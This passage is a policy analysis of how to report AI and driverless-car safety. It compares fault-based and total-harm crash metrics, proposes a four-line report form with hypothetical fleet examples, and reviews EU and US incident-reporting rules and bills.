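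The duty is narrower than the definition suggests, because it applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. According to draft guidance from the European Commission (2025), makers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents, so a death like Adam's would more likely fall under that duty. For AI in medical devices, the Act leaves most injury reports to the existing device rules, which also use the words "directly or indirectly" and cover events that might have led to harm.

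Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* gave August 2, 2026 as the expected start for the Article 73 guidance. In November 2025, however, the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules that the reporting duty depends on, to as late as December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A lack of Article 73 reports from 2026 is therefore not evidence that few incidents occurred.

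Two public databases use broader tests. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs one, which collects incidents from news reports. The other, the nonprofit AI Incident Database, takes submissions from the public.

| Record | Link required between the AI and the harm | Are near misses included? |
|---|---|---|
| US Standing General Order | The vehicle was in the collision, or its performance contributed or allegedly contributed | No |
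| EU AI Act, Article 73 | The system's incident or malfunction directly or indirectly led to serious harm | No |
| OECD monitor | The AI's development, use or malfunction directly or indirectly led to harm | Yes, as "hazards" |
| AI Incident Database | An AI system is implicated in an alleged harm | Yes |

The AI Incident Database could list the Raine case based only on the family's allegation. Listing allegations is a sensible way to spot problems early, but the number of such entries depends heavily on what interests journalists and lawyers.

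Even a perfect database of AI incidents would omit errors made without AI, which are half of the comparison. According to estimates in ecancer, radiologists could have spotted 20% to 30% of interval cancers on the previous mammogram. The AI group in the Swedish trial had 82 interval cancers, so about 16 to 25 could have been spotted earlier, and a database might record each of these as an AI incident. It would record none of the 19 to 28 missed cancers that the same estimates imply for the standard group.

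## Reporting fault and harm reduction as separate results

Nobody can yet say how often chatbots do harm, but driverless car companies already hold most of the data needed to report both a harm rate and a record of legal fault. People who follow the industry disagree about whether a safety measure should include fault at all.

### The case for measuring fault

It seems unfair to hold every collision against a robotaxi's software, because a robotaxi can't control who hits it. Koopman disagrees with this argument, which he lists first among those his opponents make. A statistical version of the argument is harder to answer.

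Suppose a fleet normally has 30 at-fault injury crashes and 70 other injury crashes per 100 million miles, and a bad software update doubles the at-fault crashes to 60. Chance typically moves a count by about its square root, so the 30 extra crashes are about 5.5 times the usual variation in the at-fault count, but only three times the usual variation in the total. An engineer watching for bad updates would therefore do better to count only at-fault crashes, as long as somebody can label them correctly without waiting years for a court.

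Negligent driving still matters when total harm is falling. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman and Widen (2024) point out that courts judge each case on its own facts, so having saved 1,000 lives does not excuse a homicide. They imagine a fleet that cuts pedestrian deaths by 90%, but every remaining death happens because a car rolled through a stop sign. The harm rate would be excellent, but the company could prevent the remaining deaths by making its cars stop at stop signs.

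Good statistics may not satisfy the public either. Koopman, in *Statistically Safer Does Not Really Matter for Autonomous Vehicles*, predicts that after each bad crash people will ask whether they would have avoided it themselves. He imagines road deaths falling from 40,000 to 40, where all 40 are horrific deaths that no human driver would have caused. People might well be outraged, but that wouldn't justify going back to human drivers, because 39,960 more people would die.

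Finally, fault helps determine who pays an injured cyclist's hospital bill, which a harm rate can't do. Making careless drivers pay also gives them a reason to be careful. If robotaxi companies paid for every crash their cars were in, other drivers would have less reason to keep their distance. Compensation doesn't have to depend on fault, though. A reader of Koopman's article says that in several European countries, a motorist who hits a cyclist pays regardless of who was to blame. The reader says crashes fell significantly as a result, but gives no figures.

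### The case for counting every crash

Koopman mainly argues that a company has less incentive to build cars that avoid crashes caused by other people's mistakes if it gets no credit for doing so. One company might build them anyway, but he doubts that every competitor struggling to catch up would. Insurance weakens the incentive further, because a company can pay a somewhat higher premium and still make money.

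Fault measures also reward a company for blaming someone else. Koopman describes two robotaxis that hit the same vehicle during a single tow. In its report, the company blamed the tow truck for "improperly" positioning the vehicle, but it later issued a recall to fix the problem. Koopman also worries that machine learning will make systems better at avoiding blame without reducing total harm. This is plausible, since some planners already choose their paths using a score that ignores being hit from behind.

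Companies can also leave out crashes in which they were only partly at fault. Koopman and Widen give an example much like Koopman's left-turn crash, in which the company argued that the injuries shouldn't count because the other driver was more at fault. The oncoming car was in a turn-only lane, so the robotaxi predicted that it would turn. When the car went straight instead, the robotaxi stopped in its path. But the robotaxi could have waited for the car to pass, and late at night the wait would probably have been short.

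Some crashes are nobody's fault. If companies report only deaths that were their fault, deaths in these crashes won't appear in any company's record, and an increase in them could go unnoticed.

Most of these arguments are compatible with those for measuring fault. Determining fault helps people identify careless driving and decide who pays, while a full count of crashes shows how many people get hurt. A company has to choose between the two measures only if it publishes a single number. In that case it should publish the full count, which at least includes the at-fault crashes.

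### Two limits instead of one score

Koopman and Widen propose that a fleet should have to pass two tests:

*at-fault crash rate < human at-fault crash rate*

*total crash rate < human total crash rate*

Separate tests prevent a very good result on one rate from making up for a bad result on the other, as it could if the two were averaged into one score. Koopman and Widen would also let a company call a crash "not at fault" only if its share of the fault was negligible, perhaps less than a few percent, so a company that was 40% to blame would have to count the crash as at-fault.

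The table shows how three hypothetical fleets would do over 100 million miles. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, or 377 over that distance. We assume that human drivers are at fault in half of those crashes.

| | At fault | Others | Total | At-fault crashes against humans | All crashes against humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 189 | 188 | 377 | | |
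| Fleet A | 0 | 400 | 400 | 100% fewer | 6% more |
| Fleet B | 30 | 70 | 100 | 84% fewer | 73% fewer |
| Fleet C | 220 | 30 | 250 | 16% more | 34% fewer |

A is the safest of the three fleets by fault alone, but B is the safest by harm, with 300 fewer injury crashes than A over the same distance. A's company, unlike B's, could truthfully advertise that its cars had never been at fault.

The two counts together also show what is wrong with A. Compared with human drivers, it has 189 fewer at-fault crashes but 212 more that weren't its fault, so it gets into the second kind more than twice as often. Koopman wants to publish both measures partly because comparing them can show whether robotaxis made the roads safer or only shifted the blame to human drivers.

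Fleet C has the opposite problem. It hurts fewer people than human drivers do, but it drives carelessly more often. Someone who looked only at total harm would approve it.

The two tests are part of a longer list. Koopman and Widen also want companies to compare their cars with human drivers on similar roads and in similarly equipped cars, follow the industry's own safety standards, and fix any particular behavior that is unreasonably dangerous. They say companies shouldn't shift risk onto vulnerable people or use a test driver as a scapegoat for a badly run program.

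The comparison with similarly equipped cars matters because good hardware can hide the effect of bad software. Suppose automatic emergency braking makes a car 20% safer, but switching on the automated driver then makes it 10% more dangerous. With the automated driver on, the car is still 12% safer than an older car without the braking system, but people would be safer driving it themselves.

In their paper on redefining safety, Koopman and Widen define a system as acceptably safe if it meets a set of constraints, only one of which is reducing total risk. They add that deciding who is to blame doesn't change whether a loss occurred.

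### Objections to separate limits

The most serious objection is that strict limits could lead to more deaths. Koopman and Widen cite a 2017 report, by Kalra and Groves of the research organization RAND, that popularized the view that cars 10% safer than human drivers are good enough to deploy. Fleet C easily meets that standard. Keeping it off the road until its at-fault rate improved would mean 127 more injury crashes for every 100 million miles that people drove instead.

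Koopman and Widen reply that the public is unlikely to accept deaths from blatant traffic violations, even if total deaths fall. This may be true, but it doesn't help the people hurt in those 127 crashes. A better reply is that the company could probably fix much of C's careless driving, so regulators could let the fleet keep operating on condition that it improved. The objection is strong against using the fault test as an automatic ban but much weaker against publishing the result, because people who disagree about what to do with C still need to know that its at-fault rate is high.

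Another difficulty is that nobody has a good at-fault rate for human drivers. The 50% in the table is a guess. Robotaxi crashes also come with better video evidence, so the labels wouldn't mean quite the same thing. Koopman concedes that fault measures aren't ready. He says their supporters still need to work out:

- who would assign blame, and who would pay for that without biasing the result
- how to divide blame in a way that makes engineering sense
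- how to treat pending cases and settlements
- how to allow for companies having more bargaining power than the people they injure
- how to reward defensive driving

The longer list is weak in a different way, because many of its items have no threshold. Koopman and Widen want "vanishingly small" amounts of negligent driving, which human drivers don't achieve, and a hostile regulator could use the ethical requirements to reject almost any fleet. It is easier to check whether a fleet shifts risk onto vulnerable people. Koopman and Widen quote Goodall's example of a vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians, which may be unacceptable even though it saves 900 lives. Waymo's results show no sign of this trade-off. Crashes that injured motorcyclists fell 82%, and crashes that injured pedestrians and cyclists fell even more.

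### A four-line report form

We adapted the form below from Koopman and Widen's separate tests, adding one line for contribution and one for the reference driver. At the top, the company would state the miles, dates, places, road types and software versions covered.

| Line | What to report | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Harm rate | Crashes per million miles at each level of severity, against a human benchmark, whoever was at fault | The company supplies miles and crashes; an outside research group sets the benchmark |
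| 2. Contribution | How many crashes the system's driving contributed to, how many it didn't, and how many are unclear | Independent reviewers with access to the company's logs and video |
| 3. Reference driver | How much harm a named reference driver would have avoided, and how much it would have added | The company runs the simulations; an outside group repeats a sample |
| 4. Legal fault | Each finding, with the share of fault, who decided it and in which state, plus settlements and open cases | Insurers and courts supply the findings; the company lists open cases |

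A company could mislead readers by comparing its own at-fault crashes with all human crashes. Fleet B would then appear to have 92% fewer injury crashes instead of 73%, and Fleet A would appear to have 100% fewer. To make this harder, the company should publish the list of crashes behind each figure. Waymo already does this, with a file that links its results to the federal crash reports.

Using tows to measure crash severity can also make a fleet's crashes look more serious than they are. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the driverless vehicle was towed, compared with 159 in which the other vehicle was. Jang attributes the difference to companies collecting any car that can't go on driving itself, even if it has little damage.

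**Line 2**, "Contributed to 0 of 400 crashes", would be misleading if the reviewers had read only the company's own narratives or had counted unclear cases as "no". The two reviewers of each crash shouldn't know whose car it was. In one of Jang's tests, a language model judged whether people would normally have reported a crash to the police, and changing only the operator's name changed its answer in 14% of cases. Some of those changes may be ordinary inconsistency, and human reviewers might do better, but hiding the name takes almost no effort.

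The reviewers' pay shouldn't depend on pleasing the company. A regulator could charge every company a small fee per mile and choose the reviewers itself. If two reviewers each spent 10 hours on every one of Fleet A's 400 crashes, the reviews would take 8,000 hours, about a year's work for four people. That is affordable for a fleet that drives 100 million miles.

**Line 3.** "A human would have hit her harder" is misleading unless the company says which human it means and how fast that human was driving. The company should choose the reference driver before the crashes happen, and say whether this driver picks its own speed or starts at the robotaxi's speed. It should also run the simulation on near misses, not only on crashes its cars failed to avoid.

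The question "would a human have avoided this?" may need more than one answer for a single crash. Koopman lists five points at which the Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian should have done better. By his account, an alert human might have reacted too late to avoid hitting her but wouldn't have dragged her, so a single answer would leave out either the impact or the dragging.

**Line 4.** "Never at fault" is misleading if the company has settled 50 claims and has 30 still open, or if it counted every crash in which it was 50% or less to blame as somebody else's fault. The state matters because a claim that would succeed in California may fail in Texas. Insurers should report the findings directly to the regulator, because a company has a reason to leave some out.

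### The form filled in

Here is the full form filled in for Fleets A and B. The first line and the at-fault counts come from the earlier example, and the rest is made up. The reference driver is careful and competent, and chooses its own speed.

| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Injury crashes against a benchmark of 377 | 400, or 6% more | 100, or 73% fewer |
| 2. Contribution | Yes 150, no 210, unclear 40 | Yes 38, no 55, unclear 7 |
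| 3. Crashes the reference driver would have avoided | 140 | 33 |
| 4. Legal fault, decided by insurers in Texas | At fault 0, other party 320, settled 50, open 30 | At fault 30, other party 60, settled 6, open 4 |

A's figure in the first line is uncertain. With 400 crashes, and treating the benchmark as exact, A's true rate could be anywhere from 4% below the human rate to 17% above it. So A may be no worse than human drivers, but there is no evidence that it is better. B's true rate is 68% to 78% below the human rate, so chance can't explain the gap between the fleets.

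A's engineers can use the second and third lines to decide what to investigate. Most of the 150 crashes might have involved needless braking. If a fix prevented the 140 that a careful driver would have avoided, and caused no new crashes, A would have 260 injury crashes, or 31% fewer than human drivers. The fourth line would barely change, because A already has no at-fault findings, so a company that tracked only legal fault would have no reason to make the fix.

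B's company also needs to improve. Its 30 at-fault crashes hurt people, and its overall record is not a defense in any of those cases. Someone choosing between the two fleets should still choose B.

### Why crash reports alone are not an evaluation

It would be simpler to judge fleets by the crash reports that companies already file. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, argue that records kept for regulators are useful for spotting failures, but don't by themselves show which system is safer. They describe five kinds of mismatch between the records and the claims people base on them. Applied to crash reports, these are:

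- **What the record measures.** A count of reported crashes is not a measure of safety. It includes both scuffed bumpers and deaths.
- **Exposure.** A fleet that drives ten times as far will have more crashes even if it drives better.
- **Conditions.** A truck on a Texas highway and a taxi in San Francisco face different dangers.
- **How events get into the record.** Some companies' cars detect and record more than others, and two companies may report the same crash. Jang found that 3,031 reports of crashes on public roads described only 2,668 separate incidents.
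- **Who controls the evidence.** The company writes the report and holds the logs.

The *Autonomous Vehicle Safety Data Act*, from the office of Rep. Kevin Mullin, gives a typical count. NHTSA recorded over 3,000 crashes involving driverless vehicles and Level 2 cars between 2021 and mid-2025, with 53 deaths and 303 injuries. Those numbers are a good reason to collect better data, as Mullin wants, but they combine two very different kinds of automation and don't include mileage, so we can't tell from them whether either kind is safer than a human driver.

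California's disengagement reports have similar problems. Companies testing automated cars had to report how often automated driving ended, for example because the test driver took over. Lin and colleagues note that the state never meant these reports to rank companies. A company could improve its figure by testing on easier streets or by discouraging its drivers from taking over.

Lin and colleagues propose an "evaluation contract", in which evaluators start from the claim they want to test, then specify the outcome, exposure, conditions, how the data are collected and who makes the comparison. The idea is sensible but untested, and the paper doesn't apply it to any real fleet. The four-line form is one way to apply it to driverless cars.

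The paper also describes a problem that no form can remove, which is that the company has both the best evidence and the strongest interest in the result. Lin and colleagues wouldn't exclude companies, since without their mileage and logs there would often be nothing to evaluate. They suggest publishing the methods and having outsiders repeat the analysis. The form applies this suggestion by giving outsiders a part in each line.

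### What regulators would have to require

Companies with poor records are unlikely to fill in such a form voluntarily. In June 2026 NHTSA withdrew AV STEP, a proposed voluntary program for overseeing driverless vehicles. According to Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026), the agency noted industry comments suggesting that few companies would have joined.

The most useful proposal so far is the U.S. Senate's *AV Safety Data Act* (2026), a bill that Senator Markey introduced in January. Companies would have to send NHTSA a monthly report containing:

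- miles driven on public roads, by model, major software version, county and type of road, and whether anyone was in the car
- collisions that injured a pedestrian, a cyclist or someone in another vehicle
- unplanned stops, such as a car stuck in a traffic lane or in the way of an ambulance, including how long each lasted

NHTSA would have to publish the data in machine-readable form and couldn't cut back the requirements for 10 years. Anyone could use the mileage to calculate a harm rate for any company and check whether a new software version had made it worse. The records of stops would help reviewers find harms that involve no crash.

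A rival bill, the SELF DRIVE Act, would require less. Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* says companies would report serious crashes and, every quarter for at least five years, their total miles. The new system would replace the Standing General Order. Covington listed the bill among those before Congress in mid-2026.

A fair comparison requires mileage by city, not just total miles. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. A fleet with 4 per million would have about twice the human rate if it drove only in Phoenix, but 40% less than the human rate if it drove only in San Francisco. Readers couldn't tell from a national total which comparison was closer to the truth. Limiting the reports to serious crashes would also leave out many minor rear-end strikes.

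The form would still have gaps under the Senate bill. To measure the harm rate, regulators should also require miles by time of day. To assess contribution and make comparisons with the reference driver, companies would have to keep the logs and video from the 30 seconds before each crash, give reviewers access to them, and report how often their cars brake hard. NHTSA asked Zoox for much of this, but only after people had been hurt. For legal fault, companies and their insurers would have to report how each claim ended, so that readers could distinguish crashes an insurer blamed on somebody else from those the company paid to settle.
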